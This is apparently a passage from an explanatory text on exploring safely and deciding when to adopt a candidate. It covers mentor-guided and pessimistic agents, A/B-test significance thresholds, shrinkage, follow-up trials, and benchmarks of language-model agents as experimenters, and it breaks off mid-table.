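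The 2025 paper also covers systems whose actions change their later situation and that nobody resets. It compares the system's total reward with the mentor's when both start from the same place, so if the system enters Hell when the mentor would have reached Heaven, the reward it misses in every later round counts as loss. A deviation from the mentor's path can reduce total reward by at most T. If the total chance of deviating shrinks as T grows, the expected loss grows more slowly than T, and the system performs nearly as well as the mentor while asking her less and less often.

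Plaut and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It requires heavy computation and must measure unfamiliarity perfectly, which is a major open problem in machine learning. A pharmacist must also be immediately available, including during the early rounds, when queries are most frequent.

If the system proposes advice and the pharmacist vetoes anything dangerous, she may miss some dangers, because someone can reliably avoid a dangerous course of action without being able to recognise it when a machine proposes it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, expect this in complex environments, where a mentor might never happen to take a long and strange sequence of actions and might not see its danger either. Asking the pharmacist what she would do avoids this problem.

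### Agents that must try everything

Cohen and colleagues also asked what happens to an agent that explores on its own and is certain to learn the best behaviour eventually. Such an agent is called *asymptotically optimal*. In any environment that a computer could simulate, including random ones, its expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current position. This is a weak requirement because past mistakes don't count against the agent. An agent in a trap meets it once it does as well as any agent could in that trap.

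Even so, the demand is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, every event that such an agent could cause either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their term, incapacitated. The proof assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's future reward never approaches the maximum for good.

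First, the agent must keep trying every plan that a computer could carry out, without end, in every situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tries one plan ten times in such a situation, then never again. Another possible environment behaves identically until the eleventh attempt, which would bring the maximum reward for ever. The agent's experience would be the same in both environments, so it would never make the eleventh attempt in the second one either. It would then always fall short of the best possible reward, which contradicts the guarantee.

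Even a small risk of destruction adds up when it is repeated. If a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most about 0.004% after 1,000. Unless the opportunities eventually stop recurring, its chance of surviving indefinitely is zero.

"Incapacitated" is a strong word for that escape. Cohen and colleagues argue that it fits because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself. They accept that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had that power. A medical advice system that can only choose among harmless messages would satisfy the theorem without coming to harm. The result is therefore a warning about agents with wide powers, but only those that must succeed in every computable environment.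 If designers can rule out most environments in advance, their system doesn't need to keep testing them.

A slightly weaker version holds for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time. Their destruction may remain possible, but no longer regularly. The theorems cover a form of Thompson sampling extended to general environments, because it too keeps trying everything.

An agent that gives up the guarantee accepts that it may never find something better. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. One always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, but there is a 50% chance that it will never give 1. The agent values each round's reward at 90% of the one before. Trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If a trial in round 100 fails, however, the chance that the action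 will ever give 1 falls to 1 in 103. Another trial then has an expected value below 0.46, so the agent stops trying. If the action starts to give 1 in round 1,000, the agent will never find out and will get half the reward it could have.

This agent loses potential rewards, but it can stop before it tries something fatal. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out.

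They also propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and almost stops handing over control. In a simple simulated environment with traps, it outperformed both a weak mentor and several asymptotically optimal agents.

### Optimism and pessimism about the unknown

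Bandit methods such as UCB are optimistic. They assume an untested option is as good as the evidence allows, which leads them to test it and correct any mistake, but a single mistake could be fatal. A pessimistic system assumes the option is as bad as the evidence allows, so it may never test it, and its mistakes can go unnoticed forever.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, made the degree of pessimism adjustable. Their agent considers its most probable models of the world, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy whose worst case across those models is best.

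Suppose the letter is worth 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system has three models of what automatic advice would do.

| Model | Probability | Value of automatic advice |
|---|---|---|
| Works well | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Works slightly | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Disastrous | 0.03 | 0 |

The average value of the advice is about 0.58, so a system that maximises expected value would send it. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps only the first two models and would also send it. With β = 0.98, it also considers the disastrous model and doesn't send the advice. It would send the advice if evidence lowered the probability of disaster below 2%. Since the agent won't gather this evidence by itself, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, whom it asks when acting as she would might bring noticeably more reward.

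"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that plans for the worst case and can ask a mentor for help. The paper proves that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its requests for help die out. It also proves that, for any type of event in a class chosen beforehand, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. Designers therefore don't need to list the disasters they fear. But the agent achieves this by avoiding novelty, and the theorem applies equally to good events that have never happened, so the agent would probably not be the first to try a new cure. The calculations are also impractical for a real system, so designers would have to use approximations.

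Extreme pessimism has done badly in practice. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which a program that always planned for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. Maximin is similarly flawed in Manski's example, because the planner keeps the baseline whatever the trial finds.

Minimax regret is less extreme, but it leads to nearly the same decisions when losses are large. If giving an unfamiliar patient the new treatment can gain 1 or lose C, Manski's formula assigns it to a share 1/(1 + C) of such patients. For C = 1,000, this is about one patient in a thousand, and the largest possible regret is 0.999 per patient, compared with 1 if nobody gets the new treatment. Hedging therefore gains almost nothing, and the share approaches zero as C grows.

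Running many trials makes optimism more dangerous, because even a small chance of irreparable harm in each one adds up. The case for many small trials was that a few large successes make up for the failures, but no success can make up for irreparable harm. An organisation that accepts this reasoning would keep candidates that could do such harm out of the common pool until other evidence, such as the pharmacists' own records, had made them familiar.

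Never acting can also do irreparable harm. Liaw and Plaut set the value of abstaining at zero, but some patients who get the letter will not phone, and a few of them may bleed to death in surgery. If this kills two patients in 10,000 and automatic advice would kill one, a system that always abstains causes one avoidable death per 10,000 patients. The letter then has a known death rate, and the clinics have to compare it with the risk of automatic advice instead of treating the letter as safe.

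## Deciding from trial results whether to commit

After trialling a candidate whose possible losses the organisation can bear, the system has to decide whether the resulting estimate is good enough to act on. Many organisations adopt a candidate if its result is statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that a candidate with no effect would have less than a 5% chance of doing as well. This rule doesn't take into account how much the organisation could gain or lose from the candidate, or the results of similar candidates.

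### The adoption rule

Let Δ be the candidate's true effect and c the cost of adopting it, in the same unit. Adoption is worth Δ − c, and the baseline is worth 0. The system doesn't know Δ, but the trial gives it a posterior, so it should adopt if

E[Δ | trial result] > c.

The system should adopt if the posterior mean exceeds the cost of adoption. The spread of the posterior doesn't matter if losses are linear and the system can't collect more evidence before deciding.

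The rule is equivalent to a significance test with a different threshold. If a trial with n units measures an effect x, the one-sided p-value is 1 − Φ(x√n/σ). A better result lowers the p-value and raises the posterior mean, so the posterior mean passes c at a single value of x. Using the p-value at that x as the threshold produces the same decisions. Sudijono and colleagues proved this equivalence for any prior and any utility that increases with the effect. A company can keep its p-value software and change only the threshold.

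With a normal prior, the posterior mean is θx + (1 − θ)M, where M is the prior mean and θ is again the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences. Setting this equal to c gives the smallest result that justifies adoption:

x* = c + (c − M) × σ²/(ns²).

For the shop firm, if adoption costs nothing, this is the 180/n percent given earlier. The table also gives it in standard errors and as a p-value.

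| Shops in the trial | Measured gain needed | In standard errors | Threshold for the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.90 | 0.03 |
| 37 | 4.9% | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.18% | 0.19 | 0.42 |

With ten shops, the result is so noisy that the firm should mostly trust its pessimistic prior, so the threshold is stricter than 5%. With 1,000 shops, almost any measured gain is enough to justify committing. The 5% rule is right only for trials with about 13 shops. If the firm applied it to the best plan, which has 27 trials of 37 shops each, the plan's value would fall from 3.49 to 2.53.

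### Netflix's thresholds

Sudijono and colleagues found that the best p-value threshold was closer to 0.5 than to 0.05 for a trial with five million users in one of Netflix's programmes. Netflix's typical candidate does little harm, and if the prior mean effect were exactly zero, the firm should adopt every candidate with a positive result. In a simulated example with a similar prior, the usual rule lost up to nearly 80% of the returns, depending on the number of ideas and users.

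The case of a zero prior mean shows how the loss can be so large. A firm that requires a result z standard errors above zero then keeps a share e^(−z²(1 − θ)/2) of the trial's value, where θ is the share of the variation in results that is real. At the simulation's cutoff of z = 1.96, the firm keeps 83% of the value if θ is 90%, but only 20% if θ is 16%. The one-sided 5% rule has a lower cutoff of 1.645, which would limit the loss in this simple case to at most 74%.

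Sudijono and colleagues then calculated what would make the 5% rule optimal for the same programme. Adoption would have to cost about nine times the size of the prior mean. This is roughly a year's work for several engineers or data scientists, which they consider realistic for some ideas but not others. Alternatively, the firm would have to weigh losses about sixty times as heavily as gains, or believe that almost no candidate is beneficial.

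These multiples describe Netflix's prior and would be very different elsewhere. For the shop firm's 37-shop trials, an adoption cost of 1.6% of revenue, a third of the prior mean's size, would make the 5% rule optimal. The analysis also changes only one factor at a time, but Sudijono and colleagues accept that a moderate cost, some dislike of losses and a slightly worse prior could together justify a strict threshold. They object that, in their experience, many firms follow statistical tradition without measuring any of these factors.

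### The case for a strict threshold

Fat tails strengthen the case for a strict threshold when adoption has a cost. In an overview of how to estimate effects from many A/B tests, Azevedo and colleagues considered a typical Bing experiment with 20 million users and used a fat-tailed prior close to their estimates for Bing. The table compares their thresholds, in standard errors, with those for a normal prior that roughly matches the mean and variance of the same data.

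| Cost of adoption, as a gain in the main measure | Fat-tailed prior | Normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| 0.05% | 3.61 | 5.69 |

A threshold of 2.39 standard errors corresponds to a p-value of 0.0085. It is strict because most changes at Bing do almost nothing, so even a significant result is often luck. But a cost of 0.01% would be millions of dollars at the value Bing's staff placed on improvements, so the best threshold would be lower for a change that is cheap to build and maintain.

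When few of the changes tested work, a larger share of the significant gains are false positives. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a median success rate of 10% among organisations that run many A/B tests. At that rate, 100 of every 1,000 tests would involve a change that works, and tests with 80% power would detect 80 of them. About 22 of the other 900 would show a significant gain by chance, so 22% of the apparent successes would be false. Lowering the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, as some statisticians have proposed, would cut this share to about 4%, but with the same number of users the tests would miss half of the changes that work instead of a fifth.

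A false positive often does little harm, because adopting a change with no effect loses only the cost of adoption. It does more harm if a team spends the next two years building on it. Sudijono and colleagues suggest that a firm launch a change on weak evidence but invest in further ideas of the same kind only on strong evidence. The argument that strict thresholds are needed because false positives slow later innovation is plausible but untested, and they know of little research on the size of this effect. They also accept a conservative threshold for experiments that aim to learn about people, and for unusual candidates about which past tests provide little evidence.

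### Why the best result disappoints

A trial's estimate is the true effect plus noise. When a system picks the candidate with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one with favourable noise, so its estimate is usually too high. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*.

Suppose the clinics test ten reminder schedules. The true effects of such schedules average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 kept appointment per 100, and each trial has a standard error of 2. The results then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. The highest of ten normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the schedule with the highest result will appear to gain about 3.4 kept appointments per 100 on average.

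*Shrinkage* corrects this by pulling a noisy estimate towards the average of comparable candidates. Here θ = 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the average is zero, so the posterior mean is 0.2 × 3.4 ≈ 0.7. If adoption is worthwhile only for a gain of more than 1 appointment per 100, the raw estimate justifies it but the shrunken one doesn't. With four times as many patients in each trial, the winner would appear to gain 2.2 and would actually gain 1.1. Larger trials therefore reduce the exaggeration and also yield a better schedule.

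If the prior is accurate, the system doesn't need a further correction for having compared ten schedules. The posterior for each schedule depends on the prior and that schedule's own data, whether or not the clinics tested any others.

A normal prior shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, but a fat-tailed prior shrinks small estimates proportionally more than large ones. The Bing thresholds imply that a measured gain of 0.054% should shrink to 0.010%, while one of 0.081% should shrink only to 0.050%. A normal prior would shrink them to 0.021% and 0.031%. A firm using it would be too optimistic about ordinary winners and too sceptical of the rare large successes that account for much of the total gain.

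The system can estimate the amount of shrinkage from past trials. One method, by Coey and Cunningham, splits each past test at random into two smaller ones and uses the first result to predict the second. If schedules that gain 4 in the first half gain only 1 on average in the second, a result of 4 from a test of that size should shrink to 1. When all the trials have the same standard error, a result known as Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean directly from the distribution of past results:

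posterior mean = x + (standard error)² × (slope of log m at x),

where m(x) is the density of the measured effects. For the ten schedules, the slope at 3.44 is −3.44/5, so the formula gives 3.44 − 4 × 0.688 ≈ 0.69, as before.

Both methods assume that the new candidate resembles the old ones. Someone has to judge whether a phone call is similar enough to past text messages, and that judgment can change the decision. Old data may also overstate the new candidate's likely effect if the easy improvements came first, because later candidates will then have smaller effects.

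### Rounded buttons and seven million users

In 2023, Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported that rounding the corners of a website's buttons raised the click-through rate by 55%. Kohavi and colleagues, who had together reviewed thousands of A/B tests, found this hard to believe because most changes they had seen moved the measured outcome by less than 1%. They repeated the comparison on three large websites, one for the SeaWorld theme park in Orlando and two for a Norwegian retailer.

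| Test | Users or visits | Increase in click-through rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original website | 919 | 55% | 0.037 |
| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million | 0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG (home improvement) | 2.3 million | 0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs (general goods) | 2.0 million | 0.73% | 0.09 |

The three new tests together gave an estimated increase of 0.21%, with a p-value of 0.08. If rounded corners help at all, the original estimate was therefore more than 200 times too high.

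The original test was so small that it was very unlikely to produce an estimate that was both realistic and statistically significant. On the original site, 7.19% of visitors clicked the square button, and the two groups had 445 and 474 visits. The standard error of the difference was about 1.7 percentage points, so only an observed relative increase of roughly 46% or more could reach significance. Kohavi and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2% increase would have needed about 516,000 users per group. If the true increase were 2%, a significant positive result would overstate it by a factor of about 28 on average.

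Shrinkage would have given a much better forecast. Suppose the true increases from such changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 1%. The original test had a standard error of about 24%, so θ is about 0.0018 and the estimate of 55% shrinks to 0.1%. A fat-tailed prior would shrink it less, but even a rough prior would show the claim was doubtful.

This replication tested only one claim, so it doesn't show how often A/B tests in general mislead. The websites and buttons also differed from the original ones, although Kohavi and colleagues doubt that this could explain such a large gap. Even their tests were too small to settle whether the effect is exactly zero; SeaWorld's had only a 39% chance of detecting an increase of 0.21%.

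Kohavi and colleagues recommend tests with high power, while the allocation results for Bing and Netflix favour running many small tests. The two recommendations serve different purposes. A small test can be good for choosing between versions, especially if the change is nearly free, but its raw result predicts the gain poorly.

An implausibly large result can also be a sign of a fault. When the Wikimedia Foundation tested rounded corners on a donation box, donations appeared to fall by 15%. A statistician found that a bug had disturbed the assignment to groups, so the treatment group's share of the data fluctuated between 50% and 100%. Comparing the actual group sizes with the planned ones is a quick check that a system can run before it analyzes the outcome.

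### Deciding now or testing again

When a trial's result is unclear, a third option is to collect more data. In *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026) propose a statistic called the *A-value*, the cost of a follow-up study at which a decision-maker should be indifferent between running the study and deciding at once. If the study costs less than the A-value, she should run it.

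The derivation uses the minimax regret rule, so it needs no prior. The best plan has a cutoff τ. The decision-maker adopts if the estimate is at least τ standard errors above zero, keeps the baseline if it is at least τ standard errors below, and tests again if it is in between. A more expensive follow-up lowers τ. The A-value is the follow-up cost at which τ equals the observed estimate's distance from zero, measured in standard errors.

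For a follow-up as precise as the first trial, the A-value is a share of the standard error that depends only on how far the estimate is from zero. The figures below come from results that Epanomeritakis and Viviano report.

| Distance of the estimate from zero, in standard errors | A-value as a share of the standard error |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 20% |
| 0.10 | 15% |
| 0.40 | 7% |
| 0.90 | 2.4% |
| 1.96 | 0.15% |

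Suppose a trial suggests that a schedule would lead patients to keep 1,800 more appointments over its lifetime, with a standard error of 2,000. The estimate is 0.9 standard errors above zero, so the A-value is 2.4% of 2,000, or 48 appointments. If a second trial costs as much as 300 kept appointments are worth, the clinics should adopt the schedule now. At that cost, a second trial would be worthwhile only if the estimate were within about 200 appointments of zero. The customary cutoff of 1.96 standard errors would make sense for deciding whether to test further only if another trial cost as much as about three kept appointments are worth.

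The calculation assumes that both trials give unbiased, normally distributed estimates of the same effect, and that the precision of the second is fixed in advance. It also assumes that the cost of testing doesn't depend on the effect, so it leaves out the benefit people lose while they wait for a good candidate. Leaving this out is reasonable when the delay is short and the period of use is long. For the clinics, a year's delay accounted for most of the cost of testing, and including it would strengthen the case for deciding now.

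A funder with many unclear results can rank the possible follow-ups by A-value divided by cost and pay for them in that order until the budget runs out. It then decides on the programmes without follow-ups by whether their estimates are positive or negative. Epanomeritakis and Viviano proved that this procedure's worst-case average regret exceeds that of the best possible rule by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√J, where J is the number of programmes.

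They calculated A-values for 42 evaluations of programmes that give cash to poor households, assuming that each programme would expand to $10 million, with gains over one year. The median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean about $310,000, so a few very uncertain programmes account for most of the total. If each follow-up cost $500,000, only three of the evaluations would be worth repeating.

The A-value ranking combines how inconclusive a result is with how much harm a wrong decision could do, which simpler rankings treat separately. A Kenyan study with a p-value of 0.38 and a standard error of 1.0 has an A-value of about $30,000, while a Bangladeshi study with a p-value of 0.28 and a standard error of 10.6 has one of about $198,000. The Kenyan result is less conclusive, but a wrong decision in Bangladesh could do much more harm. A Rwandan study with an even larger standard error has an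 A-value of only about $1,300 because its result is clearly positive.

The programme at the top of the list shows a weakness of the A-value. In Nepal, the estimated effect on monthly consumption was −$3.9 per $100 transferred, with a standard error of $37. The A-value's theory requires that effects of at least 0.76 standard errors be possible. Here that is $28 a month, or $340 in a year, which is hard to believe for a transfer of $100. A method that estimates a prior from all 42 programmes gives the Nepalese result almost no weight and ranks a follow-up near the bottom, because another study that noisy would be very unlikely to change the decision.

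In simulations based on the 42 programmes, the A-value ranking produced the most welfare when Epanomeritakis and Viviano deducted administrative costs. Without that deduction, it did best for budgets of fewer than 13 follow-ups and about as well as ranking by p-value for larger ones. However, the simulations treat each published estimate as the true effect. Because noisy estimates vary more than true effects, this puts any method that relies on shrinkage at a disadvantage. The A-value is most useful when comparable trials are scarce and the organisation has checked that effects as large as the standard error are credible.

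### From a trial to full adoption

When a candidate does worse after adoption than in its trial, the winner's curse is often the main reason. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published academic studies of nudges (small changes in how people are presented with a choice) with 126 trials by two American "nudge units" that worked with governments. Those trials covered 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the academic studies and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which low statistical power made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

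But a correctly measured effect can also shrink or disappear when everyone receives the candidate. The people in a trial may differ from the rest of the population. Suppose a reminder gains 6 appointments per 100 among younger patients and none among older ones. If 80% of the trial's patients are younger but only 30% of all patients are, the trial will measure a gain of 4.8 per 100, while full adoption will gain 1.8.

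*Interference* occurs when one person's treatment affects another's outcome, and it can create a gain that exists only in the trial. Suppose the clinics message patients when an earlier appointment becomes free, and 100 such slots open each month. If half the patients get the messages and are twice as likely to claim a slot, they take 67 and the others take 33. The messages appear to have a large benefit, but the clinics still fill only 100 slots, so sending the messages to everyone would gain nothing. The clinics could detect this by randomly assigning whole clinics instead of individual patients, but they would have far fewer units to compare.

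The timing of effects matters too. If a new message gains 5 appointments per 100 in its first month and the gain halves every month after that, a three-month trial will measure an average gain of 2.9 per 100. Over five years, the average is less than 0.2. Other effects build up slowly, and a short trial will miss them.

Delivery often gets worse as a programme grows. In a trial, two experienced nurses might phone every patient who misses a visit. Across the network, busy receptionists might reach 60% of them, which would cut the gain from 4 appointments per 100 to 2.4, even if their calls were as persuasive as the nurses'.

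People may also change their behaviour once a policy is permanent. If patients learn that missing a visit brings a phone call and a choice of convenient times, some will miss visits on purpose. Patients in a small, brief trial have little reason or opportunity to do this.

A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't solve any of these problems, because it would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. If the clinics expect a share k of the effect to remain after full adoption, they should adopt only if k times the posterior mean exceeds the cost. With k = 0.5, the posterior mean has to exceed twice the cost. They can estimate k by comparing the effects measured in earlier trials with those seen after adoption.

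### Small pilots and representative samples

A common remedy for unrepresentative trials is to recruit people who match the target population. In *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) found that this can lead to worse decisions when the pilot is small. In their model, a candidate moves from a pilot to a larger follow-up trial, and then to adoption, only if the result is significant at each stage.

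A small pilot will probably miss a good candidate whoever is sampled, so the design should give good candidates the best chance of passing. Each person recruited adds signal in proportion to the effect in their group, but everyone adds the same amount of noise, so including people from groups with smaller effects dilutes the result. Li and colleagues proved that when the budget is small enough, the best pilot recruits from a single group. The choice of group depends on its expected effect, how well that effect predicts the effect in the whole population, and the cost of recruitment. If the groups hardly differ in the first two respects, the best choice is the group that is cheapest to recruit, which is the group researchers use in a convenience sample.

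They illustrated this with a programme that teaches pupils that ability can grow, using figures from a real trial with 6,320 students. They expected an effect of 0.10 standard deviations in the most promising type of school. Their assumptions about the other types imply an overall average of about 0.056. A pilot with 300 students would detect an effect of 0.10 about 11% of the time and one of 0.056 about 6% of the time. Recruiting only from the most promising schools was best for pilots with fewer than 323 students. A representative sample did better than recruiting only from those schools above 823 students, and was close to the best possible design above about 2,000.

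In a large pilot, noise matters little, and the main danger is that the effect has a different sign in the chosen schools than in the population. Even for a small pilot, the result depends on the significance test. Li and colleagues point out that earlier work on minimax regret, which doesn't require significance, found no such dependence on the budget. An organisation that used a posterior mean could also adjust for the difference between its sample and the population. The finding therefore applies to choosing which candidates to test in a larger trial, and doesn't support adopting a candidate for everyone because of a pilot in that candidate's most favourable setting.

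### Comparison groups after adoption

Many of the ways a trial can mislead become visible only after full adoption, when there is usually no comparison group left. Staged exposure provides a comparison group until its last stage. An organisation can keep one for longer by leaving a small random group, often called a holdout, on the baseline.

Suppose the clinics have 100,000 appointments a year, patients keep about 80% of them, and the old reminder schedule stays in use for 5% of appointments. After a year, the estimated difference in attendance between the old and new schedules has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the new schedule loses 1,600 appointments a year, it lowers attendance by 1.6 points, or 2.8 standard errors. The clinics would probably notice a loss of that size, but not a loss of half a point.

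If the new schedule gains 2,000 appointments a year, a holdout that keeps 5% of appointments on the old one forgoes 100 of them. Suppose that, despite a favourable trial, there is still a 10% chance that the new schedule backfires and loses 1,600 appointments a year. The expected loss from a one-year holdout is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 80 = 82 appointments. If the holdout reveals the fault with three years of use remaining, and the clinics can switch back freely, it saves 4,800 appointments. The expected saving is 480, nearly six times the expected loss.

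The clinics should decide in advance how they will use the result. As with adoption, they should keep the schedule unless its expected loss over the remaining years exceeds the cost of switching back. They should base this decision on a posterior that combines the original trial with the holdout, giving the trial less weight if patients' behaviour has changed since it ran.

Whole clinics would have to stay on the baseline, because a holdout of individual patients would not reveal the problem with the free slots. Patients who got messages would still appear to benefit at the expense of those who didn't. With 2 of 40 clinics held back, and attendance that varies between clinics by 4 points, the standard error would be about 2.9 points. Comparing each clinic with its own earlier attendance could reduce this error, as could introducing the change to clinics in random order and using those still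 waiting as the comparison.

Some checks need no comparison group. Records of how many patients received each message would reveal weak delivery, and a count of free slots filled across the network would show whether the messages had only moved appointments from one patient to another.

A firm that measures the total gain from its changes by withholding them all from one group of users can also use that group to correct later estimates. Suppose the measured gains from twenty adopted changes add up to 10%, but users who received the changes do only 6% better than the group that didn't. The raw results then overstated the combined gain by two thirds, because of the winner's curse, fading effects or overlap between changes. The firm could multiply the next year's estimates by 0.6 until it knows which of these was responsible.

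## Language-model agents as experimenters

A statistician can program all the rules described so far before the experiments begin. An organisation could instead describe its problem to an agent built on a language model, show it the results as they arrive, and let it decide what to try next. The agent has to propose candidates, choose which ones to test, interpret the results, and stop at a sensible point. It may do some of these tasks well and others badly, and the organisation can rarely tell which from the agent's final answer.

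### Early tests on bandit problems

A bandit problem gives an agent a fixed set of options, so it mainly tests how the agent chooses among them. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described such problems in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* In the main version, one of five buttons gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The prompt contained the rules and a record of earlier presses, and the model chose the next button, usually for 100 rounds.

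Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested language models on a task of repeatedly choosing among buttons. They tried more than 30 prompt designs and found only one combination of prompt and model that explored well, which was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, room to reason step by step, and a history that an outside program had condensed into counts and averages. The same combination failed when the history was left raw. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped pressing the best button altogether in more than 60% of its runs, even over 500 rounds. A greedy rule, which always repeats the option with the best average so far, fails in the same way because it never returns to a good option that started badly. In some other set-ups, the model pressed all the buttons about equally often until the end.

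In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why language models explore too little, using three sizes of Google's Gemma2 model. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger versions tried 65% of the buttons on average and the smallest tried 40%. They tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten rounds. The researchers also asked the largest version to calculate every button's UCB score and act on it. It identified the right button 87% of the time. Even when its calculation was correct, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64%). When the researchers made it try every button once at the start, it nearly matched UCB.

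Training can increase or reduce how much a language model explores. After further training on bandit rewards, the share of buttons that the smallest Gemma2 model tried rose by 12 percentage points. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, explored less after it was trained to complete tasks. When left to explore, it discovered 18.8% of an environment's checkpoints, down from 28.5% before the training. A likely reason for the difference is that bandit rewards increase when the model finds a better option, while a task reward depends only on finishing the task.

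### Newer models and noisy measurements

These older results don't describe current models, but newer models still commit early. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) tested models up to GPT-5 on search problems with tempting but inferior solutions. In one, the agent had to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow peak. GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum with 36 queries but only 72% with 48. A few lines of code that spread 80% of the queries across the whole range and used the rest near the best point found reached 94% and 97%, respectively.

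Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved the models' performance. JafariRaviz and colleagues proved that this can't improve on an optimal searcher in their tasks. Splitting the queries probably helps the models because each run is a new chance to avoid an early mistake.

Those tasks had no noise, so an agent never needed to repeat a measurement. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) added noise in a simulated laboratory called Wellocate. Each of its 160,000 candidates is a string of four letters, and only 7% work at all. The agent has 60 measurements, four per round, and uses each to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. Readings vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 7.3%. At the end, the agent picks one candidate.

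The table covers two sets of candidates. One is computer-generated, and the other is built from real data on the protein GB1, with the letters scrambled so that no model could recall the answer. The best candidate in each set has a value of 8.76. The simple rule tries small changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round.

| Who chooses | Generated: share of re-tests | Generated: value of final pick | Protein: share of re-tests | Protein: value of final pick |
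|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the generated set, every campaign starts from a candidate worth 6.87. The simple rule achieved 53% of the possible improvement, and the models achieved between 40% and 47%.

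The high re-testing shares came mainly from a shortage of ideas rather than excessive caution. Most of the new strings the agents proposed didn't work. On the protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates on average. A running summary of the readings changed the share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, although a similar summary had been essential for GPT-4. Karim and Keon then gave the agents a list of ten untried candidates, ranked by a simple statistical model. The three agents that had re-tested most did so much less, and on the protein, the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 rose by more than three units.

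Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed enough candidates but re-tested too few of them. In 78% of its campaigns on the generated set, its final pick rested on a single reading, even though it sometimes wrote more than 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning before a round. Re-testing its top three candidates in the last round would have recovered only about 23% of what it lost by picking the wrong one, because by then it had dozens of candidates with one reading each, too many to distinguish with four measurements.

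GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the simple rule on the protein, though the lead is uncertain. The rule had an advantage in this comparison, because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which number worked best. The agents had no tools, so an agent that could run statistical software might do better.

Naming options with scrambled letters prevents a model from using what it has read, which can help or mislead it. In *Semantic Bandits* (2026), misleading names for three options raised the normalised regret of Qwen3-32B from 0 to 0.79. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite tried nearly all the options whatever their names, and its regret rose only from 0.13 to 0.27. A name acts here like an unstated prior, so if the clinics' staff label one reminder schedule "improved", they may influence how often an agent tests it.

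### Spending $2 million on experiments

Real research requires all four skills at once. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 artificial medical databases, each with genetic data, protein levels, health records and some heart scans for 54,000 imaginary people. In each database, up to six of 2,941 anonymously labelled proteins drive a heart disease, and others only appear to. The agent has 30 turns to analyse the data, name the drivers, and state whether a drug should inhibit or activate each one.

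The agent can also buy simulated experiments. A cell perturbation costs $150,000 and measures a protein's effect at the first visit, with some noise. A knockdown, which suppresses the protein in a living body, costs $400,000 and shows the effect over five years without added noise. Each agent worked with budgets of $0, $450,000 (one knockdown or three cell perturbations) and $2 million (up to five knockdowns).

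Nine models each worked once on every combination of database and budget, for 540 runs. Opus 5 scored an average of 40 out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 35. Both used nearly all of the larger budget, with almost no benefit.

| | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
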